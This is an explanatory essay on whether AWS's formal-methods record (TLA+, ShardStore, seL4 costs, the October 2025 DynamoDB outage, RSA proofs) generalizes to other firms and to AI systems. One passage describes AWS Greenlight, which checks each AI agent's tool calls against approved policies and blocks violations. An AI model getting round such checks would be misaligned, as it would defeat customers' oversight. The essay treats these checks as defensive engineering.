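# Whether the Success of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services Generalizes to Other Organizations and to AI Systems

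## What Amazon Web Services did and what it would mean for it to generalize

Formal methods are techniques that describe a computer system in mathematical terms and use logic to check the description or the program itself. Industry long considered them worth their cost only in fields such as avionics and medical devices. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the part of Amazon that rents out storage, databases and computing power over the internet, has used them on its commercial cloud since 2011. People who argue that formal methods can be worth their cost in ordinary software cite AWS more than any other company.

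In December 2026, AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, introduced a service for controlling AI agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses and carries out actions for a user. According to ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*, he cited AWS's use of formal methods on its own cloud for more than a decade and said the new service brings the same kind of proof to agents. To judge whether AWS's success extends to agents, or even to another software company, which is a smaller step, a reader needs to know what AWS's engineers checked and what they left unchecked.

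### The basic concepts, shown on a shared counter

Suppose two sales desks share a counter of concert tickets sold, and each adds one per sale. To add one, a desk first reads the current number, then writes back that number plus one. A specification is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do. Here it could be that after any number of sales, the counter has risen by exactly that number. If both desks read 40 before either writes, both write 41 and one sale goes uncounted. A tester could run the program for weeks without triggering that order of steps.

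A model checker is a program that finds faults like this one by exploring all the states a model of the system can reach, up to stated limits, and looking for a violation. Two desks making one sale each can interleave their steps in six ways, and four of them lose a sale. Ten desks can interleave their steps in more than two quadrillion ways, so engineers usually check a simplified model with a few desks instead of the full program.

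The usual fix is a lock, a marker that a desk must take before it reads and give back after it writes. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes safety properties from liveness properties. Safety properties limit what the system may do; for example, two desks must never hold the lock at once. Liveness properties require something to happen eventually; for example, every desk that asks for the lock must get it. A lock needs both kinds, because one that no desk could ever take would be safe but useless.

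An engineer can also check the same counter with an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a tool that determines whether a logical formula over numbers, strings and similar data can be true. Suppose the computer stores the count in eight bits, which can hold the numbers from 0 to 255. If the engineer uses the solver to look for a value at which adding one fails to make the count larger, it returns 255, where the count wraps round to 0. If the solver established that no such value existed, that would prove that adding one always makes the count larger.

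A proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq or HOL Light, is a program that lets people write proofs and checks each step. An engineer could use one to show that the locked counter is right for any number of desks, whereas the model checker had covered two or three. But in published projects the proof is often three to ten times as long as the code, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), and large projects often take experts years.

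Property-based testing takes much less work and guarantees less. The engineer states a property, and a program generates many inputs and tests the property on each. For the counter, it might generate thousands of random sequences of sales and readings, run each one, and compare the result with a plain tally. This testing misses any fault that appears only in sequences the generator never produces. Engineers use the term "lightweight formal methods" for writing partial specifications and checking them by model checking or testing, without a full proof of the code.

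Verification shows that a design or program meets its specification for every case the model covers, while validation checks whether the specification matches what people want. A concert organiser who gives refunds wants the count to go down as well as up, so engineers could verify the counter against the rule above and still deliver the wrong counter. Even specialists often disagree about what people want. In All Things Distributed's *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust* (2026), Cook, the Amazon vice president whose team does much of this work, says that getting groups to agree on rules is one of the biggest challenges. He says Amazon had this problem when its staff tried to settle exactly what AWS's own access policies mean.

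Every proof also assumes that the checker, the compiler, the hardware and the model of the environment are correct. These make up its trusted base. A proof about the ticket counter assumes that the processor lets only one desk take the lock at a time. If the model leaves out crashes, the proof does not cover a desk that fails while holding the lock.

### Four strands of work

AWS's oldest use of formal methods is checking designs. Engineers model a planned system in TLA+, a specification language that Leslie Lamport based on basic set theory and logic. The model includes the system's surroundings, including network errors, disk failures, machine crashes and actions by human operators. A model checker named TLC then searches the combinations of these events for violations of the properties the engineers specified. TLC does not check the code itself. When engineers ask how they can know that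 the code implements the verified design, Newcombe and colleagues reply that "we do not know". Since 2019 AWS has also developed P, a language for describing a system as state machines that exchange messages. The team behind S3 (Simple Storage Service), which stores customers' files and other data, used P when it changed the service so that anyone who stores an object and then reads it gets the new version. *Systems Correctness Practices at Amazon Web Services* (Brooker and Desai, 2025) reports that P helped the team remove several design bugs early.

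Where security depends directly on a piece of code, AWS goes further and proves properties of the code itself. The program Firecracker runs customers' virtual machines and separates them from the host computer. Its engineers used Kani, a verification tool for Rust programs, to prove key properties of the channel through which a virtual machine reaches its simulated disk and network card. Those properties hold whatever the software inside the virtual machine does. Another team sped up RSA, a widely used encryption scheme, by up to 94% on one of Amazon's own processors and proved in HOL Light that the faster code was correct.

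AWS also analyses the access policies that its customers write, which set who can access which data. It uses SMT solvers to tell a customer, for example, whether a policy leaves a storage area open to the public, and it has since replaced the engine that enforces these policies with a verified one. AWS calls its work with solvers, model checkers and provers "automated reasoning". *How academic collaboration delivers real-world security to Amazon customers* reports that one solver, cvc5, handles about a billion checks a day across AWS.

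*Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node* (Bornholt, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) gives the fullest account of AWS's lightweight use of formal methods. It describes ShardStore, the program that keeps customers' data on S3's disks. ShardStore had more than 40,000 lines of frequently changing Rust and already held hundreds of petabytes during a gradual rollout. The team judged a full proof impractical for a storage system of that size and complexity, so it instead wrote reference models, small programs that offer the same operations as the real components but work in the simplest possible way. For example, the reference model for one intricate index structure on disk is a plain lookup table. The reference models total 450 lines, about 1% of the implementation.

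A test program then generates random sequences of operations (store, fetch, delete, clean up, reboot), applies each to both the real component and its model, and compares the results. The team runs tens of millions of these sequences before every deployment. The design allows a crash to destroy certain recent writes, so the team relaxes the comparison for crashes and uses the extended model to define which writes may be lost. For tasks that run at the same time, the team uses two model checkers. Loom explores all interleavings of small, critical pieces of code, and Shuttle randomly samples interleavings in tests too large for Loom.

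These checks stopped 16 issues before they reached production. One closely resembles the lost ticket sale. A task wrote part of the index to a new place on disk, but before it recorded where, a clean-up task ran, found no reference to the new data and discarded it, so the index entries were lost. Adding a lock fixed the bug. Two of the 16 issues were errors in the reference models that serve as specifications.

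Two formal methods experts worked on ShardStore full time for nine months, and another joined for three. After that the storage engineers, none of whom had a background in formal methods, took over most of the work. In later slides, Bornholt and colleagues report that a third of the engineers had written new models or checks. The team put the models in the same language and code base as the product, so that a developer who changes the code without updating the model breaks the build. This counters model drift, the growing gap between a specification and a system that keeps changing. The trade-off is a weaker guarantee. Bornholt and colleagues had no effective automated check for crashes during concurrent operations. They also report that a human reviewer found a bug that their tests should have caught but missed, because every test used a cache so large that the faulty code almost never ran.

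### From the 2015 article to the 2025 survey

The claim that formal methods were worth the effort at AWS rests mainly on two articles by its engineers. In the earlier one, Newcombe and colleagues reported that Amazon had used TLA+ on 10 large systems and that seven teams were using it. They wrote that in every system it had either exposed subtle bugs they were sure they would not have found otherwise or given them enough understanding to attempt bold optimizations. Engineers from entry level up had learned the language and obtained useful results in two to three weeks, some of them on evenings and weekends.

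The main example is DynamoDB, a database that copies customers' data across several data centres. Tim Rath, who designed its replication and fault-tolerance mechanisms, had already tested it extensively with simulated network faults and found some bugs by writing informal proofs. He then learned TLA+ and specified the design in a couple of weeks. The model checker, running on ten machines, found a bug that could lose data and that nobody had noticed. The shortest sequence of events that triggered it had 35 steps. The checker later found two bugs in other algorithms, both serious.

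*Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2014), a preprint of the article, gives figures for six of the models. The table mentions PlusCal, a notation that is closer to ordinary programming than TLA+ is and that a tool translates into TLA+.

| System | Part modelled | Length of model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3 | Low-level network algorithm | 804 lines, PlusCal | 2 bugs, and more in proposed optimizations |
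| S3 | Background redistribution of data | 645 lines, PlusCal | 1 bug, and another in the first proposed fix |
| DynamoDB | Replication and group membership | 939 lines, TLA+ | 3 bugs |
| EBS (disk volumes for virtual machines) | Volume management | 102 lines, PlusCal | 3 bugs |
| Internal lock manager | Lock-free data structure | 223 lines, PlusCal | More confidence; missed a liveness bug |
| Internal lock manager | Replication and reconfiguration | 318 lines, TLA+ | 1 bug; verified an optimization |

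The engineers missed the liveness bug because they had not checked liveness. The 2015 article also describes a class of failure that the method could not catch, in which a brief slowdown makes clients repeat their requests, the repeats add load, and the service stays unusable even though no step violates the logic of the design. The article warns that "mileage may vary" with other tools or in other problem domains.

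Marc Brooker, a co-author of that article, surveyed the practice ten years later with Ankush Desai. They correct the earlier account by reporting that many engineers struggled to learn TLA+ and become productive with it as use spread beyond the initial teams. That difficulty led AWS to adopt P. Brooker and Desai also describe PObserve, a 2023 tool that partly addresses the question of whether code matches its design. It checks whether the P specification allows the behaviour recorded in a running system's logs. It covers only logged runs, but it works in production as well as in testing.

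The survey also uses a broader definition. Besides model checking and proof, Brooker and Desai count "semi-formal" approaches such as property-based testing, random input generation and monitoring running systems, so the success they report belongs to a larger and less laborious set of techniques than the one in the 2015 article. They also give more weight to speed. Modelling a protocol for Aurora, a relational database, showed engineers how to reduce a distributed commit from 2 network round trips to 1.5. They report simulation and early research on self-sustaining overload, but no settled method for dealing with it, and they still see the steep learning curve and the academic character of many tools as barriers. Overall, they conclude that AWS has seen "excellent returns". Both articles predate the large AWS outage of October 2025.

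### The argument and its four targets

People who carry the AWS record over to a new case rely, often without spelling it out, on an argument of this form:

1. AWS gained more from formal methods than it spent on them.
2. It did so because of certain features of its situation.
3. The new case shares those features.
4. So the new case will also gain more from formal methods than it spends on them.

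AWS's engineers cite prevented bugs as evidence of what they gained from formal methods, along with benefits that have little to do with bugs. AWS's *An unexpected discovery* reports that formally verified code often runs faster than the unverified code it replaces, and that engineers find the verified code easier to update and operate.

The claim about causes requires a list of AWS's relevant features, and AWS's own staff have identified most of them. One is scale. At millions of requests per second, combinations of failures that a designer would dismiss as too rare to matter do occur, and a company that large can spread the cost of one specification over a lot of business. Another is demand. Cook says in the All Things Distributed interview that customers ask for this work, so it gets funded, which "simply wasn't true at my previous employers". A third is the stability of interfaces, the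 sets of operations through which one piece of software uses another. The ShardStore team concentrated on components whose interfaces had stopped changing much, because constant rewriting would have made the models much harder to maintain.

How widely the argument applies depends on that list. It would not apply to a company with a thousand customers if the gain required enormous scale, but it would apply to almost any software company if the gain required only a tool that an engineer can learn in three weeks. The answer may also differ from strand to strand, because a design model of a few hundred lines and a machine-checked proof of cryptographic code take very different amounts of work.

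The new case can be another organization, such as Intel, Microsoft, Meta or a firm with a few dozen engineers. People there design chips or write programs much as people at AWS do, so the same kinds of specification and many of the same tools can be used there too. Whether premise 3 holds then depends on the organization's size, its customers and the stability of what it builds.

The program being verified can also be code that an AI model has written, since a proof about a program holds regardless of who or what wrote it. Cook similarly argues that AWS can apply its existing proof tools to the changes that AI coding agents make. At AWS, the agents have begun to write the specifications as well. MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Coding Tools at AWS re:Invent, Including Bug-Finding Project C2* (2026) describes Project C2, in which an agent drafts a formal description of what some code should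 do and attempts to check the code against it.

For AI agents, what gets checked is a series of actions, such as moving money or changing a booking, and the specification is a rule about which actions the agent may take and in what order. Cook's example is a rule that calls to two procedures must strictly alternate, as taking and releasing the ticket counter's lock must. Garman's new service, AWS Greenlight, compares each call that an agent makes to an outside tool with policies that the customer has approved, and blocks calls that violate them, according to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026). The check doesn't cover how the model arrived at the action.

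The most distant target for generalization is the AI model itself, whose behaviour comes from billions of numbers adjusted in training rather than from instructions an engineer wrote. A proof about the model would have to cover its behaviour on every input within a stated range, and someone would first have to specify precisely what it must or must not do. Amazon Science's *A decade of mathematical certainty*, a retrospective on ten years of this work at AWS, presents automated reasoning as a path to AI systems that are "provably safe and reliable". That phrase could describe a model with proven properties or an unproven model inside proven checks.

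## What the AWS record can and cannot show

The argument's first premise is that AWS gained more from formal methods than it spent on them. None of AWS's main articles compares total costs with total savings, so outsiders have to judge from the cases that AWS describes. Some conclude that verification is affordable for ordinary software, others that it is worth the cost only under special conditions like AWS's, and still others that the record is too weak to show much either way.

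### Three readings of the record

Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues (2025), in *Software is Infrastructure*, cite AWS as evidence that formal methods are affordable. They point to the report by Newcombe and colleagues that engineers learned TLA+ and got useful results within two to three weeks, and contrast it with the common assumption that formal methods cost too much outside safety-critical industries. *The Business Case for Formal Methods*, by a consultant who teaches TLA+, lists AWS beside much smaller teams, including a two-engineer team at eSpark Learning that found several major bugs in two days of modelling on a project the consultant led. If a team of two can get such results, formal methods don't require an organization of AWS's size to be worthwhile.

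Mike Dodds draws a narrower conclusion in Galois' *What Works (and Doesn't) Selling Formal Methods*. The company carried out proofs for AWS-LibCrypto, AWS's encryption library. That code descended from OpenSSL, a widely used open-source library, and engineers had analysed and audited it for many years before the proofs. Dodds uses the term "gold plating" for applying formal methods only after all the cheaper methods. He writes that this limits the market to "a tiny number of security-critical components" at very cautious and well-funded organizations, because elsewhere a proof usually costs more than it is worth to the client. His example is a proof about code, while Bernardi and colleagues rely mainly on design models that took weeks, so both could be right about the work they describe.

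The sceptical view is stated most clearly in research on formal methods as a whole. *New Opportunities for Integrated Formal Methods* (2018) found that strong evidence for the effectiveness of formal methods was still scarce and rarely came from comparative studies. An earlier study listed in *Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering* (2018), a survey of professionals, found that formal methods improved code quality when engineers used them in the design phase, but that study covered only one system.

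The AWS record has the same weaknesses, though neither work singles out AWS. People working at AWS wrote the main articles and chose which systems to describe, and they did not compare those systems with similar ones built without formal methods. For example, AWS reports that automated reasoning gave the S3 team the confidence to ship updates every one to two months instead of three to four times a year. Some of the faster pace may come from better testing, however. Brooker and Desai write that 15 years earlier AWS had relied mostly on unit tests, which check small pieces of code separately, and that it has since overhauled its testing.

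Retelling can also make the evidence look stronger than it was. Bernardi and colleagues write that fixing DynamoDB's 35-step bug before implementation saved about two months on a four-month project. But Rath found that bug only after running extensive tests with simulated network faults, so much of the system must already have existed. *The Business Case for Formal Methods* reports the two months separately, as one engineer's estimate of what modelling had saved. Dodds describes a similar process inside client companies. Galois wrote a page of 30 or 40 caveats explaining what its AWS-LibCrypto proofs mean. In Dodds's experience, a client's engineers simplify such caveats, its chief technology officer hears only the results, and its publicists announce that the system has no bugs.

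Some of AWS's claims survive these objections. A model checker's 35-step trace shows that the bug was in the design, whoever reports it. AWS's engineers have also published disappointing results, including a liveness bug that a model missed and the trouble many engineers had with TLA+. The record is good evidence that the methods find serious bugs that extensive testing had missed. It is much weaker evidence that the methods were worth the effort, because that depends on what the same engineers would have found with the same time and other tools. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge part of the difficulty, which is that when engineers find and fix a bug, the failure never happens and there is hardly anything to measure.

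### Evidence that would separate the readings

The most helpful evidence would be a full list of projects, including abandoned ones, with the hours spent and bugs found on each. If companies with ordinary budgets published such lists and most had gained more than they spent, that would favour the view that verification is affordable. If the gains were lower at smaller companies or at those whose interfaces change more often, that would favour Dodds's view.

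Answering the sceptics would require comparing similar systems built with and without formal methods. Bernardi and colleagues describe one such comparison at Philips Healthcare, which used a commercial tool to generate code for X-ray machines from state tables that the tool could check formally. In one subsystem, the generated code had about a quarter as many defects per line as the hand-written code, and engineers produced it about three times as fast. This result could still mislead if the engineers chose to write the hardest parts by hand.

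Failures are another source of evidence, because a company cannot choose which ones occur. A list of AWS's outages would show how many of them formal methods address if it recorded whether a model covered the part that failed and whether the model could reveal that kind of failure. AWS writes an internal review after every outage but publishes accounts of only some. The accounts of the October 2025 outage are unusually detailed.

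### The outage of October 2025

DynamoDB, the database whose replication Rath had modelled, became unreachable in AWS's Northern Virginia region late on 19 October 2025. The data were intact, but customers' programs could not find the service. When they looked up its name in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory, they got an empty answer instead of a numerical address.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the software that keeps these directory entries up to date. A program called the planner monitors the load balancers, which spread incoming requests over many servers. It regularly writes a new plan listing which load balancers should receive traffic and how much. Programs called enactors then apply the latest plan to each endpoint, the name customers use to reach the service. Three enactors run independently in separate data-centre zones,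 so the work continues if one fails. After finishing a plan, an enactor deletes much older plans.

Craig Howard, an engineer on the DynamoDB team, added detail in a conference talk, of which Kazuya, in *AWS re:Invent 2025*, published an automatically generated transcript. With the made-up plan numbers from his talk, the failure went like this:

1. A slow enactor picks up plan 110, checks that it is newer than the plan in force, and starts applying it.
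2. Only one enactor at a time may update an endpoint. The slow one fails to get the lock several times in a row and waits longer after each attempt, while the planner keeps producing new plans.
3. A faster enactor applies plan 145 to all endpoints and begins its clean-up.
4. The slow enactor at last gets the lock on the main endpoint and applies plan 110 over plan 145. It does not repeat the check from step 1, whose result is now out of date.
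5. The clean-up deletes plan 110 because it is so old. The main endpoint now points to a plan that no longer exists, and the directory has no addresses to return.

The next plan should have repaired the damage within moments, but every further update failed. With each update, the enactors also recorded the previous plan so that operators could return to it, and their code could not handle a missing one. Many of the operators' repair tools also failed because they relied on a working enactor. The engineers could have restored the directory without these tools, but fixing some of them first made the repair faster. They restored the directory at 2:25 a.m., a little over two and a half hours after the failure began.

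AWS's checks had caught a similar clean-up bug in ShardStore before release.

### The rule that the system broke

The rule is that the system must never delete the active plan. Engineers call such a rule an invariant, a condition that must hold in every state the system can reach. In a notation close to the one that model checkers read, it is:

□ (current_plan > 0 → ¬ deleted[current_plan])

The box means "always", the arrow "if … then", and the hook "not". Plan numbers start at 1, so the formula means that at every moment, if a plan is active, nobody has deleted it.

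Within days of AWS's report, Younas built a small model of the system with one planner and two enactors, described in *Reproducing the AWS Outage Race Condition with a Model Checker* (2025). He wrote it in Promela, the language of the model checker Spin. Spin found a sequence of steps that violates the invariant. The fast enactor applies plan 4 and starts deleting old plans, beginning with 1 and 2. The slow enactor then makes plan 3 active, and the fast one deletes it. The violation disappeared when Younas made the relevant steps atomic, meaning that no other process can act between them. He stresses that he knew the answer in advance and had to guess at AWS's internal design.

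Demirbas (2025), in *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition*, used ChatGPT to translate Younas's model into TLA+. The translation treated an enactor's work as a single atomic step, so the checker could not find the race. When Demirbas split the work into receiving a plan, applying it and cleaning up, the checker found the violation. An engineer who had started with the coarser model could have concluded that the design was safe.

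His account also shows how hard it is to infer a design from outside. Demirbas thought AWS had split the work for speed. Howard said that his team hardly cared about the enactors' throughput, and that it gave each endpoint a separate lock because a single lock for all of them would have made the system more complex.

### Coverage and model drift

Howard said that even a formal model made at the beginning "wouldn't necessarily have helped us in this case", although these small models might suggest that a few days of modelling could have prevented the outage. He said that AWS had many formal models of other parts of DynamoDB but none of this system, so it built a TLA+ model after the outage from old design documents and comments in the code. The model showed that the original design was correct. Small changes to the code had later departed from that design and introduced the race.

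His finding is compatible with the outside reconstructions. Younas and Demirbas modelled the system as it was on the night of the failure, according to AWS's report, while AWS's engineers had modelled the intended design. A model could have revealed the race in advance only if somebody had updated it as the code changed.

Having no model of a component is a problem of coverage. In *Will there be a lesson learned on AWS 2025 East-1 Outage*, a discussion among TLA+ users, one participant asked why TLA+ had not prevented the failure, since DynamoDB's engineers use it. Another replied that they don't necessarily check everything with it. According to Amazon's 2022 paper on DynamoDB, which a third participant quoted, engineers specified the core replication protocol in TLA+ and extend the specification whenever a new feature affects the protocol. So AWS had an up-to-date model of how DynamoDB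 keeps copies of the data consistent, but none of the system that directs customers to the data.

*Formal Methods Only Solve Half My Problems*, a short paper Brooker wrote for a 2022 workshop, says that companies rarely attempt full verification and instead model the interactions that engineers expect to be tricky. This saves effort but leaves out parts that only look simple. In hindsight, Howard described the enactors as running a consensus algorithm, a procedure by which several machines settle on one result. Consensus algorithms are a classic use for TLA+, but for years the system had looked like a program that kept directory entries up to date.

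Model drift is harder to solve because it affects systems that engineers have already modelled. When a developer changes the code, an old model can still pass every check even though it no longer matches the program. AWS had ways to limit this before the outage, such as ShardStore's shared code base and PObserve's checks of logs, but both require a model and continuing work. The figure of two to three weeks to learn TLA+ leaves out this upkeep. For a system in use for ten years, maintaining the model could easily take more work than building it.

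AWS also used artificial intelligence to reduce that effort. Howard's team wrote its model with help from Amazon Q, the company's AI assistant, which also proposed invariants. The team then had the assistant compare the model with the source code running on the day of the outage. Some of the differences it found were simplifications in the model, such as a fixed queue of plans, whereas the real planner never stops producing them. Other differences had led to the race condition. The engineers fixed the code and repeated the comparison, which helped give them confidence to switch the automation back on. They had validated the fix by 22 October and installed it in every region by 28 October.

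Howard called this comparison "game changing". If it works reliably, it could make models worth keeping for far more software, because comparing a model with changing code by hand is slow and dull. But it gives a weaker guarantee than a proof. A language model that finds no difference may have overlooked one, whereas a model checker covers all the states of its model up to stated limits. At AWS the same assistant also helped write the model, so it could have misunderstood the code in the same way both times. Howard said that people still had to judge its results. When the team used the assistant to search the logs from the outage, it pointed to an event at 6:49 that was an effect of the failure, which had begun at 6:48.

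### Overload, latency and cost

The directory fault explains only part of the outage. DynamoDB was reachable again by 2:40 a.m., but the disruption lasted until 2:20 that afternoon, more than 14 hours after it began. Much of the delay came from EC2, the service that rents out virtual machines. Its managing software holds a lease, a time-limited claim, on each physical server and needs DynamoDB to renew it. Many leases expired during the outage, and when DynamoDB came back, the managing software tried to set them all up again. According to AWS, each attempt took so long that it timed out before finishing, and new attempts joined the queue. The software made no further progress until engineers limited the incoming work and restarted machines to clear the queues.

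For example, suppose a manager handles 100 lease requests a minute in order of arrival, and each request expires after ten minutes. A queue of 500 clears in five minutes. With 5,000 requests, the manager completes the first 1,000 and then reaches requests that have already expired. If it spends as long on expired requests as on live ones, and each expired request adds a new one to the back of the queue, the new ones will also expire before their turn. Every step follows the rules, but the manager keeps working without completing anything. Researchers call this a metastable failure, one that persists after its original cause has gone.

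Such failures are a large part of what Brooker had in mind when he wrote that formal methods solve "at most half my problems". Engineers usually check models for safety and liveness, but a designer also needs to know how long customers will wait, what the service will cost to run, how much hardware it needs and what it will do under overload. The answers depend on quantities that these models usually leave out, such as the 100 leases a minute in the example. Brooker's teams use prototypes, equations and simulation to answer such questions, but he finds that prototypes take too long to build, equations become difficult for complex systems, and simulation results depend heavily on assumptions. He would like to use one formal model both to check correctness and to predict performance.

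"Half" is a figure of speech, but there is some evidence on overload. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (2022) found that metastable failures caused at least 4 of 15 major AWS outages over a decade. A substantial share of AWS's major outages would therefore have happened even with perfect models of safety and liveness. The data don't show how many outages formal methods could have prevented, because the other 11 were not necessarily caused by design bugs that a model checker could have found.

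Researchers have begun to extend formal analysis to this area. In *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems*, Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues (2025), who all hold positions at AWS, model a server system as a Markov chain, which moves between states at random with known rates. From those rates they estimate how likely the system is to escape from an overloaded state and how long it will take to recover. Their tool reproduced many failures that companies had seen in practice, and did so in milliseconds. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026) presents a method for designing systems that tolerate such faults and applies it to three case studies. These tools are new, though, and the gains that AWS reports come from the older methods.

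### Whether formal methods also save time

Despite these limits, Brooker (2024) argues in *Formal Methods* that engineers who build large-scale, distributed or low-level systems without formal methods are probably wasting time and money. Programmers who start coding before they have settled the design often discover design mistakes in finished code and have to rewrite it. A formal model lets them find those mistakes while the design is still easy to change. Changes become much harder once a service has customers, because customers come to depend on details of its behaviour that nobody promised them.

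If Brooker is right, the first premise depends much less on evidence of prevented disasters, because a method that shortens a project can be worth using even if the bugs it finds would never have reached a customer. But he argues from experience and gives no measurements, and AWS's figure for S3 releases has no comparison group. He also limits the claim to software with well-understood requirements. He expects up-front design to be much less valuable for software such as websites or pricing rules, where requirements follow users' changing opinions and force a lot of rework.

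The summary of Brooker's interview in Antithesis' *Scaling Correctness* also mentions the challenge of applying these methods to control planes, which configure a service while other software handles customers' requests. The planner and enactors that failed in October 2025 did that kind of work.

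## Scale, fixed costs and who pays for correctness

Scale matters because a proof costs about the same however many machines run the proven code. An organization gains more than it spends if:

F + U × T < N × T × (L + S + R)

F is the one-off cost of the specification and proof, U is the yearly cost of keeping them in step with the code, and T is the number of years the code stays in use. N is the number of uses, such as servers running the code. The bracketed terms are yearly gains per use. L is the expected loss the proof prevents (the chance of a failure times its cost), S is the value of faster code or faster releases, and R is the value of extra sales or cheaper compliance with regulations.

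The following calculation uses invented numbers to compare one proof at a large cloud provider with the same proof at a firm with a hundred servers.

| | Cloud provider | Small firm |
|---|---|---|
| Servers running the code | 1,000,000 | 100 |
| One-off cost | $2 million | $2 million |
| Upkeep over five years, at $200,000 a year | $1 million | $1 million |
| Gain per server per year | $3 | $3 |
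| Total gain over five years | $15 million | $1,500 |

The provider gains five times what it spends, while the firm loses almost all of its investment. With these numbers, an organization breaks even at 200,000 servers.

The small firm could still satisfy the inequality, even without a large fleet, if a failure would be expensive enough. To break even, it needs a gain of $6,000 per server per year. Suppose its hundred servers process payments, and a certain kind of bug has a 1% chance each year of costing it $100 million. A proof that ruled out the bug would prevent an expected loss of $1 million a year, or $10,000 per server. Single faults do cause losses on the scale of $100 million outside the cloud, for example when Intel had to replace faulty processors.

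### What a proof costs

The best-documented costs come from seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls what memory and devices each program may use. A research group in Sydney used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to prove that seL4's C code behaves only as its specification allows. Klein et al. (2014) report that the kernel took 2.2 person-years and the proof 20.5. About nine of the 20.5 went into general tools and libraries that a later team could reuse. Klein et al. therefore expected that a similar kernel and its proof would take eight person-years in all, twice what a standard estimating tool gives for writing such a kernel without a proof.

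Klein's earlier paper, *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems*, gave higher figures for the cost per line. Ganssle, an outside engineer, made his own estimate and compared it with the cost of firmware, the software built into devices.

| What the figure covers | Cost per line | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Whole seL4 project, 25 person-years, including discarded work | $700 | Klein |
| The 12 of those years spent on the kernel proof itself | under $350 | Klein |
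| Kernel and proof, 22.7 person-years | $362 | Klein et al. |
| Estimate for a similar new kernel with proof, 8 person-years | $127 | Klein et al. |
| Ordinary firmware | $20–40 | Ganssle |

Ganssle's own estimate for seL4 was also about $700 a line. Much of the gap between that and $362 comes from the assumed price of labour. Ganssle assumed $200,000 per person-year and divided the total by 7,500 lines. Trustworthy Systems, the group that built seL4, uses about 8,700 lines in a cost comparison, and at that size $362 a line implies roughly $139,000 per person-year. Even the lowest estimate for a proven kernel is at least three times the cost of ordinary firmware.

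The proof had about 200,000 lines, for some 10,000 lines of C. AWS has since taken on work of similar size. The proof for its Nitro Isolation Engine, which keeps customers' virtual machines apart, has about 250,000 lines, according to NWQuantum's *Isabelle/HOL*.

The work of updating a proof depends less on how much code changes than on what the change affects. Klein et al. found that a small local optimization took about a day to program and took one person two or three days to verify. A new system call that combined existing ones also took a day to write, but the team needed about a week to adjust the proof. Adding interrupts, page tables and separate address spaces took several person-months of programming and between one and a half and two person-years of proof work.

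In the worst case, the team changed less than 5% of the code, but repairing the proofs took about a person-year, 17% of the original effort. The change introduced single-use permissions that the kernel creates when one program calls another and deletes after the reply. Earlier proofs had relied on the kernel creating and deleting permissions only under tightly controlled conditions, and the new feature did both in the middle of other operations. At Ganssle's rate, the $200,000 a year in the invented example would pay for one such change a year. Klein et al. say that a verified kernel no longer needs fixes for implementation bugs, which offsets some of the cost.

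The need to redo proofs can also hold back performance. The verified version of seL4's fastest message-passing route took 227 processor cycles, while the best unverified version took 188. Klein et al. saw no fundamental obstacle to verifying the faster version, but the extra speed did not always justify more proof work.

Few people can do this work. Hillel Wayne, a consultant, writes in *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods?* that a proof writer needs a strong background in mathematics, computer science and the subject of the program, and must also know the program and the proof tool in detail. AWS could hire such people. AdaCore's *Amazon Relies on Formal Methods for the Security of AWS* (2018) describes a group of more than 20 that had recruited well-known experts over four years. Few companies can employ the author of a tool they depend on, but AWS employs John Harrison, who, according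 to slides it presented at a cryptography conference (AWS, 2024), wrote and maintains HOL Light, the proof assistant used for its elliptic-curve proofs.

Specialists also have to work closely with the people who write the code. Andronick (2019), in *Successes in Deployed Verified Software (and Insights on Key Social Factors)*, credits much of seL4's success to having operating-system engineers and proof engineers in a single team, preferably on the same floor, discussing every change. Keeping such a team together is another fixed cost for a company whose proof work would fill only a few months a year. AI models may reduce the need for specialists, but the seL4 and RSA proofs relied on specialists.

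### What speed is worth across a fleet

AWS's clearest gain per use is in RSA, which servers use to sign messages so that others can check who sent them. According to Amazon Science's *Formal verification makes RSA faster — and faster to deploy*, engineers rewrote the signing code for Graviton2, a processor Amazon designed. RSA multiplies very large numbers, and Graviton2 multiplies about a tenth as fast as it adds. The engineers therefore used Karatsuba's algorithm, which replaces some multiplications with additions.

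The algorithm also works on small numbers. Multiplying 23 by 41 takes four single-digit products with the school method but three with Karatsuba's algorithm: 2 × 4 = 8, 3 × 1 = 3, and (2 + 3) × (4 + 1) = 25. Subtracting 8 and 3 from 25 leaves 14, and 800 + 140 + 3 = 943. The saving grows as the numbers get longer, because you can split each of the three products in the same way.

The engineers also moved some of the multiplications to a part of the processor that handles several numbers at once, and sped up lookups of stored values. Signatures per second rose from 299 to 541 for 2,048-bit keys and from 42 to 81 for 4,096-bit keys. For 3,072-bit keys, where the engineers had kept the ordinary method of multiplying, the gain was smaller, from 95 to 127.

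The proof gave AWS enough confidence to use code that was hard to check by reading or testing, but none of this speed came from the proof itself. For example, the specification for a routine that multiplies two 256-bit numbers requires the routine to put the correct product in the right place in memory and to change only what it is allowed to change. The engineers proved this in HOL Light, though the proof does not cover leaks of secret data through running time. Cook, writing for AWS, says that before AWS used such proofs, changes of this kind to cryptographic code often needed months of review.

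The value of the speed-up depends on the size of the fleet. At 541 signatures a second instead of 299, the same signing work takes 45% less processor time. If signing with 2,048-bit keys took up 1% of a fleet's computing (a hypothetical figure), the new code would free the equivalent of 4,500 servers in a fleet of a million, but less than half a server in a fleet of a hundred.

AWS's authorization engine, which decides whether each request to AWS is allowed, is an even more extreme case. Cook says that it handles more than 1.2 billion requests a second and that the verified version is 50% faster than the one it replaced. At that rate, saving one microsecond of processing per request frees about 1,200 processor cores, compared with a thousandth of a core at a company that handles a thousand requests a second.

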